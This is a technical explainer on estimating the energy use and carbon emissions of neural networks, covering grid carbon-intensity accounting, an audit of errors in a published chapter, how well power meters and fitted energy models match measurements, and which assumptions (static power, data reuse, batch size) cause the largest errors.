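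Carbon intensity doesn't always fall from year to year. In 2025, emissions from US power plants rose by 4% and generation by 3%, according to EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026), so emissions per kilowatt-hour rose by about 1%. Coal-fired generation grew by 13% that year.

### Average and marginal intensity

Each intensity in the table is an average, calculated by dividing a grid's emissions by the electricity it supplies. Marginal intensity is the emissions caused by using one more kilowatt-hour. Suppose a grid supplies 60 kWh from nuclear plants, which burn no fossil fuel, and 40 kWh from gas plants that emit 500 g of CO2 per kWh. Its average intensity is 200 g per kWh. If the nuclear plants are already running at full output, an extra kilowatt-hour has to come from gas, so the marginal intensity is 500 g per kWh.

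For the US as a whole, Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid (non-baseload)* (2026) gives 740 g, 2.2 times the average. This figure covers plants that raise and lower their output with demand, and is a rough substitute for a true marginal rate. Using it raises the estimate for a million AlexNet runs from 4.1 g to 8.8 g.

The choice between an average and a marginal emission rate depends on the purpose. An average rate suits a company's yearly total, because all users' shares then add up to the grid's actual emissions. If all US users applied the non-baseload rate, their totals would add up to more than twice what the power plants emit. A marginal rate is better for a decision, such as whether to replace a network with a smaller one. The U.S. Department of Energy (2025) also makes separate recommendations for accounting and for calculating the impact of a measure.

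Marginal rates are harder to determine, especially for a large and lasting increase in demand, which may lead to new power plants as well as heavier use of existing ones. A new plant could be a wind farm or a gas turbine, so the long-term effect may differ greatly from an estimate based on today's plants. Berget AI planned to add marginal estimates to its calculator in November 2026 and warned that they could significantly change the figures for Sweden, where the average rate is very low.

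### Location-based and market-based accounting

Companies report the emissions from the electricity they buy as "Scope 2". A location-based figure uses the average carbon intensity of the grid where the equipment runs. A market-based figure uses the emissions of the electricity the company has paid for under contract, including certificates that each represent a megawatt-hour of renewable generation. A company that buys enough wind certificates for a data centre in Texas can report zero market-based emissions from its electricity, while the location-based figure remains 333 g per kilowatt-hour.

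Other customers should not then count the same wind power in their own averages. The residual mix is the intensity of the electricity that remains after subtracting what has been claimed. Center for Resource Solutions' *2024 Residual Mix Emissions Rates (2022 Data)* (2024) subtracts Green-e certified sales from each region's generation and divides the region's emissions by the remainder. If a grid produces 100 kWh and 35 kg of CO2, its average is 350 g per kWh. If some customers claim 10 kWh of wind power, everyone else's rate becomes 35,000 ÷ 90 = 389 g per kWh.

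The certificate adjustment can be small. For TVA, the federally owned power company of the Tennessee Valley, it lowered the reported 2025 average by 2.4%, to the equivalent of 327 g. The eGRID figure for TVA's region is 406 g, but it uses 2023 data and does not cover exactly the same electricity.

The location-based average is the better default for an estimate built from operation counts. A market-based figure can fall to zero without any change in the computation or the power plants, so it is a poor way to compare the efficiency of two networks.

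### Direct and life-cycle emissions

Direct carbon intensities include only the gases released at the power station, while life-cycle intensities also include producing the fuel and building the plant. The UK's 131 g is a direct figure, and the government publishes separate factors for extracting and transporting fuel. Electricity Maps offers both versions for more than 160 zones (*New datasets*, 2025). The difference matters most on grids with a lot of wind, solar or nuclear power, where direct emissions are close to zero. Sweden's 8 g, for example, is a direct figure and isn't comparable with another country's life-cycle figure.

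### Variation by the hour

An annual average also doesn't show changes during the day. On one April day, California's intensity more than doubled between the afternoon and the late evening, according to Bloomberg Law's *EIA Grid Emissions Tool Aids Big Consumers’ Carbon-Cutting Goals*. Solar output stopped at sunset and gas-fired generation more than doubled. The intensity of PJM, a large grid in the eastern US, varied by only 8% that day. Moving a batch of inferences from evening to afternoon could therefore halve its estimated emissions in California but would hardly affect them in PJM.

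Those are average rates, and they can be a poor guide to when a computation should run. WattTime, a non-profit, raises this objection about batteries in *Measuring the Carbon Impact of Battery Energy Storage Systems*. Companies that report hourly Scope 2 emissions might charge and discharge batteries according to average rates, but the actual effect of charging depends on which plant supplies the extra power. The same applies to inference that can be delayed.

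Real-time data also omit small-scale generators and plants that companies run for their own use, according to the documentation for the International Energy Agency's dataset *Real-time CO2 Emissions from Electricity Generation*. The agency therefore considers real-time data ill-suited to reporting and points users to its annual national averages for location-based accounting.

### Auditing a published example

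Each step from operation counts to grams of CO2 is simple, but the chapter by Cerar and colleagues contains errors at several of them. One error is confusing joules with watt-hours in its three-layer example, which assumes 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on 10,000 samples.

| Quantity | Printed | Result of the chapter's formulas |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 70 µW | 0.7 µJ |
| Training | 0.7 W | 2.1 J |
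| CO2 from training | 0.175 g | 0.00015 g |

Both energy figures are given in a unit of power, and both numbers are also wrong. The chapter's formula for training adds a backward pass that takes twice as much energy as the forward pass, so the total should be three times 0.7 J. The figure for one prediction appears to be 0.7 J divided by the 10,000 samples but not by the 100 epochs, which makes it 100 times too high. The missing backward pass partly cancels the watt-hour error in the CO2 figure, so that figure is 1,200 times too high for training as a whole rather than 3,600 times.

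A later table in the chapter covers the training of three full-sized localisation networks and converts energy to CO2 correctly. For example, 152 kJ is 0.042 kWh, which at 250 g per kWh gives the printed 10.6 g. The last column of the table below is the printed energy divided by the printed FLOP count.

| Network | FLOPs (millions) | Training energy (kJ) | CO2 (g) | Energy per counted FLOP (mJ) |
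|---|---|---|---|---|
| PirnatEco | 345 | 152 | 10.6 | 0.44 |
| Chin's network | 535 | 264 | 18.3 | 0.49 |
| CNN4R | 2,479 | 2,547 | 176.9 | 1.03 |

According to the chapter, all the models trained for 200 epochs on the same kind of GPU. If so, the last column should be constant, but it varies 2.3-fold. The explanation is in the earlier paper by Pirnat and colleagues, which has the same table. They trained each network on four splits of the data and averaged the energy. PirnatEco needed 85, 15, 15 and 20 epochs, an average of 33.75. The averages for the other two networks were 37.75 and 78.75. The largest average is 2.3 times the smallest, so the energies are consistent with the formula but cannot be based on 200 epochs.

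The number of epochs also affects the comparison between networks. PirnatEco's training footprint is 6% of CNN4R's, partly because PirnatEco trained for fewer than half as many epochs. For predictions, where only the FLOP count matters, the formula gives PirnatEco a footprint 14% of CNN4R's.

The absolute energies in the table may still be far too high. Pirnat and colleagues used an Nvidia T4, which is rated at 8.1 trillion FLOPS and 70 W, or 116 billion FLOPS per watt. They had 15,723 training samples, processed in batches of 32. Their formula reproduces all three energies to within 0.3%, but only if each epoch contains 15,723 × 32 samples. An epoch normally uses each sample once, whatever the batch size. Unless the software ran 15,723 batches per epoch, the energies and emissions are 32 times too high. With that correction, PirnatEco's training would take 4.7 kJ and emit 0.33 g of CO2.

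Cerar and colleagues also estimate that locating 7.4 billion mobile devices once with PirnatEco would emit about 10 kg of CO2. At 345 million FLOPs per prediction, the T4's rating gives 3.0 mJ per prediction and 1.5 kg of CO2 for all the devices. The same calculation for CNN4R gives 11 kg, so the chapter's figure may be for that network instead.

Both publications warn that localisation will contribute significantly to carbon emissions, citing 65 trillion predictions a year, or one per mobile user per hour. By their formula, that many PirnatEco predictions would emit about 13 tonnes of CO2 a year. The true figure could be higher, because the formula assumes the GPU always runs at peak efficiency and other devices could need more frequent updates, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only 1,300 tonnes.

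## How close do the estimates come to measured energy?

An estimate can be useful without being accurate in joules. A designer choosing between two networks only needs to know which one uses less energy. Someone who has measured a few networks on a device can use the results to set the coefficients, then predict the energy of other networks on that device. The hardest task is to predict joules from published coefficients alone, for a device with no measurements. Researchers have tested estimates at all three tasks, but with meters that don't all measure the same thing.

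### What each meter includes

A wall meter sits between the socket and the computer and records all the electricity the computer draws, including what its fans use and what its power supply loses as heat. It can't show how much of the total went to the neural network. Sensors closer to the chip can, but they measure less of the machine.

| Meter | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wall meter | The whole computer | Nothing in the computer |
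| Bench meter on a board's supply line | The board or chip on that line | The power supply |
| On-board sensors of a Jetson | The processor module, with separate readings for some parts | The carrier board and attached devices |
| RAPL | An Intel processor and, on some models, its memory | GPU, disks, fans, power supply |
| nvidia-smi | An Nvidia graphics card | The rest of the computer |
| CodeCarbon | The processor and GPU, plus an estimate for memory | Disks, fans, power supply |

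RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) is a set of energy counters inside Intel processors. The nvidia-smi program reads a graphics card's power sensor through a library called NVML. CodeCarbon is a Python package that collects readings from both and converts them to CO2 emissions. If it can't read a sensor, it estimates the power, so its output isn't always a measurement.

Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, differ in whether they report memory power separately. Rodrigues, Riley and Luján (2018), in *Fine-Grained Energy and Performance Profiling framework for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a Jetson TX1, which reports power for the whole system, the CPU and the GPU, but not for memory. A comparison based on the TX1's GPU reading alone therefore misses the energy of fetching weights from DRAM. The later Jetson Xavier does report memory power separately, according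 to *Demand Layering for Real-Time DNN Inference with Minimized Memory Usage* (2022).

Most of these sensors are slow compared with a neural network. In the slides *Estimate Inference Energy of Neural Network*, Sardi, Alberi-Morel and colleagues (2026) report taking ten readings per second. A network that finishes in 7 ms could run 14 times between readings, and a single layer can finish in microseconds. The usual remedy is to repeat the run. Sardi and colleagues ran each process at least 4,000 times, which for a 7 ms network would take 28 seconds and yield 280 readings. In *Accuracy is not the only Metric that matters*, Getzner, Charpentier and Günnemann (2023) ran each layer as many times as possible in 30 seconds, divided the energy by the number of runs, and repeated the procedure up to three times, partly because CodeCarbon occasionally logged an error. CodeCarbon also can't isolate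 one program, so anything else running on the processor adds to the reading.

Repeating a measurement averages out random errors, but it doesn't correct a sensor that always reads too low. It also doesn't help if a sensor samples only part of each interval and keeps missing the same phase of the work. Repeated runs keep the chip warm and busy, so the energy measured per image may differ from what a phone uses when it classifies one photograph and goes back to sleep.

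Fitting coefficients to a sensor's readings makes a consistent error in those readings hard to notice. If the sensor reads 10% low, the coefficients are also 10% low, and the predictions match the readings as closely as they would with an accurate sensor. A model fitted to RAPL predicts RAPL readings, which are lower than a wall meter's.

Researchers must also decide whether to subtract a device's idle power. The choice hardly matters for the TX1's GPU, which idles at 0.06 W, but the Jetson Orin in *Pagoda* draws 17.9 W at idle. Based on the speed and efficiency that the paper reports, one run of BERT Large, a language network with 340 million weights, takes about 62 ms on the Orin and uses 3.5 J. Subtracting the idle power would lower the energy to 2.4 J.

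### Ranking networks

Some software uses energy estimates only for ranking. *Automatic heterogeneous quantization of deep neural networks for low-latency inference* (2020), a paper on networks for particle detectors, describes software that estimates each layer's energy from 45 nm coefficients. The estimates leave out registers and control logic and, according to the paper, have a high variance compared with real energy use. Users therefore can't set a target in joules. The software only compares versions of the same network, assuming that the one with the lower estimate also uses less energy.

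Even a bare FLOP count tracks measured energy reasonably well across a wide range of networks. In *CARB*, Nguyen and Pan (2026) measured 13,419 configurations of image networks similar to ResNet on two Nvidia graphics cards, the RTX 5090 and the older RTX 3080. They fixed the clock speeds, ran each configuration 100 times and read the energy from NVML's running total. On the RTX 5090, FLOPs and energy had a correlation of 0.91. But the configurations ranged from 8 to 200 layers and 1 to 256 images per batch, and networks that differ a thousandfold in size are easier to rank than a few similar ones.

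Nguyen and Pan fitted a separate model to each of the two cards and used both to predict the energy of 3,072 candidate configurations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95. This suggests that a designer could shortlist networks on one card for use on another, although both rankings come from predictions, not measurements. The order is less certain when networks use similar amounts of energy. For three small networks on the RTX 3080, the model predicted 11.7, 12.9 and 18.1 J, while the measured values were 15.7, 14.7 and 16.4 J. It identified the highest correctly but put the other two in the wrong order.

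A bottom-up estimate can rank networks in the wrong order if its assumptions don't match how the networks are used. Yang and colleagues estimated that SqueezeNet uses a third more energy than AlexNet. Rodrigues and colleagues measured the opposite on the TX1's GPU, where AlexNet used 1.9 times as much energy as SqueezeNet. They processed one image at a time, whereas the estimate assumed batches of more than 40 images. Adjusting the estimate to a batch size of one, as described earlier, puts AlexNet's energy at 2.9 times SqueezeNet's, which corrects the order.

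Rodrigues and colleagues also measured the convolutional layers on their own, this time on the board's CPU. SqueezeNet's layers used a third more energy than AlexNet's (1,240 mJ against 930 mJ). The order reverses for the whole network, probably because of AlexNet's fully connected layers, whose weights the chip must fetch again for each image.

The adjusted estimate gives AlexNet 1.8 times the energy of GoogLeNet, but Rodrigues and colleagues measured slightly more for GoogLeNet. Their GPU reading leaves out DRAM, which would add more to AlexNet than to GoogLeNet, so it doesn't show which network uses more energy across the whole board.

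### Layers with equal FLOPs

*Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* tests the FLOP count more directly by comparing running times on a laptop GPU, the Quadro T2000, for layers with the same number of FLOPs. Each layer in the table performs 163.84 million MACs.

| Layer | Weights (millions) | Time (ms) | Microseconds per million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 12,800 inputs and outputs | 163.8 | 6.40 | 39 |
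| Convolution, 1×2 positions | 81.9 | 3.22 | 39 |
| Convolution, 2×2 positions | 41.0 | 1.63 | 40 |
| Convolution, 4×4 positions | 10.2 | 0.45 | 44 |

The fully connected layer takes 14 times as long as the last convolution. The paper attributes the difference to parallelism, since a GPU can work on many positions of the filter at once. The last column suggests a simpler explanation for these four layers, that memory access probably limited the GPU's speed most of the time. Their running time is almost proportional to the number of weights, and at four bytes per weight the fully connected layer reads about 102 gigabytes per second. If memory was the limit, an estimate that counts memory accesses would rank these layers correctly, which a FLOP count can't do.

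Other differences are harder to predict from any count. Barba Roque and Cruz repeated the experiments on an RTX 4090, a much faster card, and changed the layer sizes in steps of one instead of twenty. As the input became wider, the running time stayed nearly level except for jumps at widths of 164, 246, 328 and 492. Layers whose number of output channels was a multiple of four ran 17% to 20% faster than their neighbours. In one series with constant FLOPs, enlarging the filter beyond 19×19 cut the time from 0.69 to 0.44 ms.

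Barba Roque and Cruz suggest that such jumps occur when data no longer fit in a cache or when Nvidia's library switches to another algorithm. Adding one channel to a layer could therefore change its energy use by a fifth while barely changing its MAC count.

The 2021 paper proposes multiplying the FLOP count by a correction factor based on the size of the input, with parameters that the user fits to measurements on each GPU. On the Quadro, the last layer in the table took 0.45 ms, and the corrected formula predicted 0.61 ms. Barba Roque and Cruz fitted the parameters again on the RTX 4090. The typical error was 2% to 13% of the range of measured times in their best experiment and 48% to 82% in their worst, where the formula predicted times close to zero. The formula doesn't include the number of channels as a separate variable, though it had a large effect on this card. The 2021 paper also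 didn't supply the code or data for its fit, so Barba Roque and Cruz may have fitted the formula differently.

Neither study measured energy, and a layer's running time is only a partial substitute for it. *NeuralPower* (2017) found that the layers of two image networks drew between 86 W and 246 W on a GPU. In VGG-16, one of the two networks, the first fully connected layer took the longest but drew relatively little power. Rodrigues and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the time and energy of AlexNet's layers on the TX1's GPU, but only 0.51 for SqueezeNet's. For GoogLeNet's layers on the CPU, the correlation was also 0.99.

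### Fitting the coefficients to measurements

Rodrigues and colleagues went on to predict the energy of convolutional layers on the TX1's CPU in three steps:

1. They estimated the number of vector instructions from the MAC count. One such instruction can handle four numbers at once, and the measured ratio was indeed about one instruction per four MACs.
2. They estimated the number of main-memory accesses from the number of vector instructions, at a fixed ratio of about 0.066.
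3. They multiplied the two counts by fitted coefficients of 3.2 nanojoules (nJ) per instruction and 33 nJ per memory access.

The user therefore only has to supply the MAC count. For nine networks, the predictions were off by an average of 7.1%. For the tenth, MobileNet, the model predicted 752 mJ and the measured value was 1,825 mJ, an error of 59%.

The paper reports that including MobileNet raises the average error to 17.33 ± 12.2%. The errors in its table have an average of 12.25% and a standard deviation of 17.33%, so the paper appears to have swapped the two numbers. The 12.25% average still makes the estimates look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the fit used data from six of the ten networks. For the other four, the average error is 19.3% with MobileNet and 6.1% without it.

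MobileNet breaks the second step. The table shows how many memory accesses the processor made for every 1,000 MACs.

| Network | MACs (millions) | Accesses per 1,000 MACs | Error of predicted energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,856 | 15.8 | 3% |
| GoogLeNet | 1,582 | 18.3 | 1% |
| AlexNet | 666 | 19.0 | 5% |
| SqueezeNet | 861 | 23.1 | 8% |
| MobileNet | 568 | 61.0 | 59% |

The model uses a rate of 16.3 memory accesses per 1,000 MACs for every network, but MobileNet's actual rate is nearly four times as high. The predicted instruction count for MobileNet is almost exactly right. If the measured number of memory accesses replaces the predicted number, the same coefficients give 1,601 mJ, only 12% below the measured energy.

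Rodrigues and colleagues don't identify the cause, but MobileNet's design may explain it. In its depthwise step, each filter covers only one channel, so hundreds of filters can't reuse the same input as they can in an ordinary convolution. With the dimensions of AlexNet's CONV3 and perfect reuse, an ordinary convolution performs 151 MACs per word moved to or from memory. The depthwise step performs 4.4, and the depthwise and pointwise steps together perform 58. MobileNet therefore eliminates most of the MACs but a smaller share of the memory accesses.

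*Pagoda* compares its calculated FLOP counts with those Nvidia's profiler recorded on an RTX 3090. The calculated counts were within 15% of the recorded ones for four networks but 37% too low for MobileNet. Many of MobileNet's layers have few channels, while the GPU works in blocks of 64 or 128, so part of the work in each block is wasted. When the researchers changed one such layer to fill its blocks, the difference fell below 6%. The calculated memory traffic was within 10% for all five networks.

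### Energy per MAC and the number of filters

Even for ordinary convolutions, the energy of a MAC isn't constant. Lahmer, Khoshsirat and colleagues (2022), in *Energy Consumption of Neural Networks on NVIDIA Edge Boards*, ran single layers on the CPUs of two newer Jetsons and read the on-board sensors. Enlarging the image, the filter or the number of input channels raised the energy in proportion to the MACs. Adding filters did not. For any fixed number of filters, the measurements lay along a straight line, but the line was less steep when the layer had more filters. Their formula is

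E = MACs per filter × (a + b × number of filters)

where a and b are constants fitted to each board. Dividing by the total number of MACs gives the energy per MAC:

| Filters | Jetson TX2 (pJ per MAC) | Jetson Xavier NX (pJ per MAC) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,792 | 2,269 |
| 64 | 539 | 924 |
| 256 | 226 | 588 |

Doubling the filters from 64 to 128 doubles the arithmetic but raises the energy by only 23% on the TX2 and 52% on the Xavier. The constant a represents work the processor does once, regardless of the number of filters. This could be fetching and arranging the inputs, which all the filters share.

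A fully connected layer on the Xavier uses 6,245 pJ per MAC. These constants give 82 mJ for AlexNet's CONV3 and 236 mJ for FC6, although FC6 has a quarter of the MACs. The bottom-up estimate for a single image gave FC6 18 times as much energy as CONV3, instead of about three times, while the efficiency estimate gave it less than CONV3. Lahmer and colleagues plot their formula against the measurements but don't give a percentage error.

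### Layers that resemble the training data

Getzner and colleagues show that a model can predict the energy of test layers almost perfectly and still fail on real networks. They measured layers with random dimensions on an Intel Xeon processor, using CodeCarbon to read RAPL. For convolutions, a model using only the MAC count had an R² of 0.998 on layers held out of the fit. R², the share of the variation that a model explains, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average.

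The same model had an R² of only 0.314 on the convolutional layers of AlexNet and three versions of VGG, another family of image networks. A separate model for fully connected layers had an R² of 0.977. Adding up the predictions of all the layer models gave whole-network estimates with an R² of 0.352, and these were generally too high, especially for the largest networks. The error came from the convolutions, which use 80% to 90% of the energy. Adding up the layers introduced little error, since the measured energies of the separate layers came to almost the same total as the whole network.

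Getzner and colleagues sampled the image size, filter size and number of channels independently, so most of their layers had combinations that no designer would choose. Adding even a few layers from real networks to the data improved the predictions considerably.

The choice of training data matters for more complex models too. *Energy Predictive Models for Convolutional Neural Networks on Mobile Platforms* (2020) tested the approach from *NeuralPower*, which predicts each layer's time and power separately. The approach averaged 77% accuracy, but this varied by 21 percentage points either way depending on which layers were used to fit the model. A simpler model based on a network's total MACs varied less, and the paper recommends it as a first approximation.

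### Microcontrollers

The energy use of a microcontroller, a small chip of the kind found in sensors and household appliances, should be easy to estimate when it runs no operating system or other programs. In *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers*, Schubert, Kasper and colleagues (2026) used one with a 64 MHz Arm Cortex-M4 processor and measured its current and voltage with a Joulescope JS220 bench meter. Their software put the processor to sleep between layers and sent a signal at the start and end of each layer, so they knew which readings belonged to which layer.

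A single linear formula, fitted to about 5,000 layers of 11 types, estimates energy from the number of MACs or equivalent operations and the number of bits read and written. The reported error is 16.6%, which is the sum of all the errors divided by the sum of all the measured energies, so layers that use more energy count for more.

That figure covers both inference and training. The error is 46.9% for inference alone and 11.4% for the backward pass used in training. The average backward pass uses about 309 microjoules and the average forward pass 53, so backward passes dominate the combined result. In inference, the error is 14% for fully connected layers and 43% for convolutions. The formula tends to overestimate energy for inference and underestimate it for training, as one would expect from fitting a single line to both.

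Schubert and colleagues consider the estimates accurate enough for choosing between architectures. But their devices run on harvested energy and must finish each layer before a small energy store runs out. Designers therefore need accurate values in joules as well as a correct ranking, and an error of 43% on a convolution would require a large safety margin.

### Larger datasets

The broadest test covers 295 architectures for images, text and audio. In *WattLayer*, Sardi, Alberi Morel and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to more than 100,000 layers and added up the predicted energies of each network's layers. According to their slides, they measured energy with CodeCarbon on three Nvidia GPUs of very different ages (the H100, the A100 and the GTX Titan X). The median error was 19.6%.

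The slides also give median errors by task, of 22%, 34% and 46%. An overall median can't be lower than the medians of all its parts, so the 19.6% must come from a different selection of networks or a different fit. Individual predictions were off by as much as 176%.

Still, the layer-by-layer model did far better than simpler ones. A straight line fitted to the total number of MACs had median errors between 53% and 2,526%, depending on the task and the training data. A formula that combined MACs, activations and weights had median errors between 49% and 265%. A MAC count may therefore predict energy reasonably well within one family of image networks but very poorly across tasks.

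Nguyen and Pan stayed within one family and report a much better fit. Their model combines hundreds of decision trees and predicts energy with an R² of about 0.99, even when its only inputs are the architecture, the batch size and the number format. In their comparison, a straight line fitted to FLOPs alone reached only 0.279.

That comparison seems to understate how well the FLOP count predicts energy. A correlation of 0.91 implies that the best straight line explains 0.91², or 83%, of the variation. Nguyen and Pan fitted their models to the logarithm of the energy and converted the predictions back. If they did the same for the FLOPs-only line, the conversion could explain the low score.

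The reported energies are probably totals for the 100 runs. For the smaller of the two types of network, the median energy is about 59 J and the median running time about 7 ms, which would require more than 8,000 W. Dividing the energy by 100 gives a plausible 85 W. This doesn't affect the correlations or ratios, but anyone who used the reported energies for a single inference would be off by a factor of 100.

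A model can also have a high R² and still make substantial errors. Nguyen and Pan predicted energy from the measured running time alone and again got an R² of 0.993, but the average error was 71 J, compared with 26 J for the full model. For the three small networks mentioned earlier, the full model was off by 10%, 13% and 25%. R² depends mostly on the largest networks in the set, so it is a poor guide to the percentage error for a small one.

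The fitted studies used the following hardware and meters:

| Study | Hardware | Meter | Test set | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigues and colleagues | Jetson TX1, CPU | On-board sensor | Convolutions of 10 networks | 12% on average |
| Getzner and colleagues | Intel Xeon | RAPL through CodeCarbon | 4 image networks | R² of 0.35 |
| Schubert and colleagues | Cortex-M4 | Joulescope | Single layers, inference only | 47%, weighted by energy |
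| Sardi and colleagues | H100, A100, Titan X | CodeCarbon | 295 architectures | 19.6% median |
| Nguyen and Pan | RTX 5090, RTX 3080 | NVML | Variants of one family | R² of 0.99 |

The last column mixes several measures, so its rows can't be ranked against each other. The best results come from tests on networks similar to those used for fitting, and the worst come from networks or layers that differ from most of the training data.

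### Predicting joules without fitting

Estimates can differ greatly from measurements because a published coefficient may describe a chip at full speed, while a measurement covers a particular program running on a whole board. Using the 45 nm coefficients and assuming perfect reuse, the estimate for AlexNet's convolutional layers is 5.2 mJ. Rodrigues and colleagues measured 930 mJ on the TX1's CPU, 178 times as much.

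Much of this gap is expected because the 45 nm figures cover only arithmetic circuits and DRAM. The CPU executed 166 million vector instructions for these layers. At the 250 pJ per instruction that Dally gives for an older Arm core, they would add 42 mJ and bring the estimate to 47 mJ. The remaining 880 mJ probably includes the energy used by other instructions, by data movement through the caches, and by the processor regardless of workload during the 0.17-second run.

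Some newer estimates start from a chip's ratings instead. King and Leleu (2026), in *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks*, compare networks across ordinary and optical processors. They assume 91.7 pJ per MAC for an Intel Xeon 8380 and 0.89 pJ for Nvidia's B200. Counting each MAC as two FLOPs, both values match the chip's rated power divided by its peak speed: 270 W and 5.9 trillion FLOPS for the Xeon, and 1,000 W and 2,250 trillion FLOPS for the B200. So although they look like coefficients for a bottom-up estimate, they are efficiency estimates, and they hold only for programs that keep the chip at its peak. Lahmer and colleagues measured 226 to 2,269 pJ per MAC on small Arm processors, which suggests how far a real CPU can be from such a figure, though the chips are too different for a direct comparison.

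Ratios from coefficient tables may be no more reliable than absolute values. In the 7 nm table, going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers cuts the energy of a MAC almost threefold and that of a memory access twofold, so a 16-bit network should use less than half the energy of a 32-bit one. But Nguyen and Pan report median energies for the two formats that differ by only about 6%. The largest difference they report for a single architecture was 1.37-fold, from 7.50 to 5.48 J per billion operations. The software may have run the 32-bit networks in TensorFloat-32 on the tensor cores, as it did in *Pagoda*, which would make the two formats more alike. Power that doesn't depend on the number format would narrow the difference further.

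Batch size had a larger effect. Energy per operation fell 5.9-fold between batches of 1 to 4 images and batches of 17 to 64, then levelled off. A single coefficient per FLOP cannot account for this drop. The bottom-up formula accounts for part of it, because it spreads the weight fetches over the batch, but it omits the energy wasted when a single image leaves most of the GPU idle.

### Coefficients measured on the same board

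*Pagoda* takes a middle course between fitting a model to networks and relying on published coefficients. The researchers ran simple test programs on the Jetson Orin, some limited by arithmetic and others by memory, and derived three values from them: 3.86 pJ per FLOP, 141 pJ per byte of memory traffic and 17.9 W of static power. The energy of a network is then

E = FLOPs × energy per FLOP + bytes × energy per byte + static power × running time

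The paper predicts running time with a roofline model, which assumes that the chip computes and fetches data at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the running time. In the tests, the Orin reached 14.7 trillion FLOPs per second and fetched 164 gigabytes per second. A network must therefore perform at least 89 FLOPs per byte to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, a ratio known as the balance point. All five networks in the study are below it. BERT performs 30 FLOPs per byte, and the LSTM, a small network that predicts the next word, performs only 0.67.

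Energy has a separate balance point, because arithmetic and memory access each add to the total energy even when they happen at the same time. On the Orin, this point is about 40 FLOPs per byte. At larger batch sizes, BERT's FLOPs per byte fall between the two balance points, so it spends most of its time waiting for memory even though arithmetic uses most of the energy.

*Pagoda* plots the networks against the model's upper limit on efficiency but doesn't give predicted energy in joules. The table shows the energy predicted by the paper's formula for three networks at a batch size of one, alongside the measured energy, which is FLOPs divided by the measured FLOPs per joule. YOLO-v8n is a small object-detection network for images.

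| Network | Estimate (J) | Measured (J) | Measured ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | 0.96 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| YOLO-v8n | 0.17 | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.038 | 4.4 |

The estimates rank the three networks correctly but are too low by a factor of about three or four, even though the coefficients come from the same board. This is partly because the predicted running times are too short. The roofline model predicts 16 ms for BERT, but the measured speed of 1.28 trillion FLOPS implies 62 ms. Using the longer time increases the static energy from 0.3 J to 1.1 J and the total estimate to 1.8 J, about half the measured energy. The same correction raises the LSTM estimate to about 70% of the measured energy. The on-board sensor also measures the energy used by the CPU, which prepares data and starts each step on the GPU, and this could explain some of the remaining gap.

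The instruction-level GPU model of Tran and colleagues comes much closer to the measured energy, but it needs the running time and instruction counts from an actual run. *Pagoda*'s results suggest that someone who can time a network but not measure its power could still remove a large part of the error.

Measured coefficients also apply only to the hardware settings used to measure them. The Orin lets users choose among some 18,000 combinations of clock speeds and active processor cores. Accessing a byte takes 141 pJ with the memory at 3.2 GHz, but 445 pJ at 0.7 GHz. In the default mode, a batch of 32 inputs to BERT takes 1.9 seconds at 62 W, or 119 J. In one of the slowest modes, the same batch requires the same number of operations and the board draws only 16 W, but the batch takes 16.7 seconds and uses 260 J.

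## Which assumptions cause the largest errors?

The table ranks eight assumptions by how much each can change the estimate for AlexNet, from 1.6-fold to several hundredfold. Two rows use measurements. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, found that an idle A100 with a program loaded draws 80 W, and Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, trained language models on six GPUs at different batch sizes. The other six rows compare results from the earlier calculations.

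| Assumption | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Static power and utilisation | 660 | A100 receiving ten images a second, with and without its idle power |
| Carbon intensity | 80 | Swedish grid (8 g per kWh) against an on-site gas generator (640 g) |
| Data reuse | 43 | No reuse against perfect reuse, batch of 1 |
| Coefficient generation and precision | 15 | 45 nm, 32-bit, DDR against 7 nm, 8-bit, HBM2 |
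| Peak against achieved efficiency | 13 or more | Energy per FLOP at batch size 1 against 128, language-model training |
| Batch size | 9 | 1 image against 64 |
| MAC against FLOP | 2 | One or two FLOPs per MAC |
| PUE | 1.6 | 1.15 against 1.8 |

Multiplying all eight factors together would double-count some errors because the rows overlap. Batch size, for example, also affects utilisation. Some large errors can be easy to remove. Looking up the right grid and year eliminates most of the carbon-intensity error, and checking one layer by hand shows which FLOP convention was used. Errors from static power and data reuse are harder to remove because they depend on how busy the device is and how the chip orders its work. A simple mistake can cause a larger error than any of the eight factors, as confusing joules with watt-hours did in the published example.

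### Static power

No count of operations includes static power, which a device draws even when it does nothing. It needs a separate term, as in *Pagoda*'s formula:

E = counted energy + static power × time

Suppose a device idles at 60 W and a small inference takes 2 ms. The static term is 60 W × 2 ms = 120 mJ, nearly three times the 43 mJ counted for AlexNet, which brings the total to 163 mJ.

Many GPUs idle at more than 60 W. Vadari measured four of them with and without a CUDA context, the state that Nvidia's software sets up when a program first uses the GPU.

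| GPU | Idle, no program (W) | Idle, program loaded (W) | Static energy in 2 ms, program loaded (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 53.7 | 80.0 | 160 |
| L40S | 35.6 | 102.7 | 205 |
| H100 | 71.8 | 121.7 | 243 |
| B200 | 181.7 | 233.6 | 467 |

The increase comes from the clock, which on the H100 rises from 345 to 1,980 MHz once a program opens a context and stays there even when nothing is running. On the H100 and A100, a driver setting that Nvidia added in late 2025 removes nearly all of the extra power, so the right idle figure depends on software as well as the chip. The network's size hardly affects it, since filling more of the memory changed the power by less than 1 W on every GPU.

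Leaving out static power distorts estimates most for small networks. Nengo's *Estimating model energy*, the documentation for a software library that counts operations, gives 0.052 mJ for a network of 125,000 weights on a GPU. An idle A100 uses that much energy in less than a microsecond. The documentation describes its figures as "very rough estimates only".

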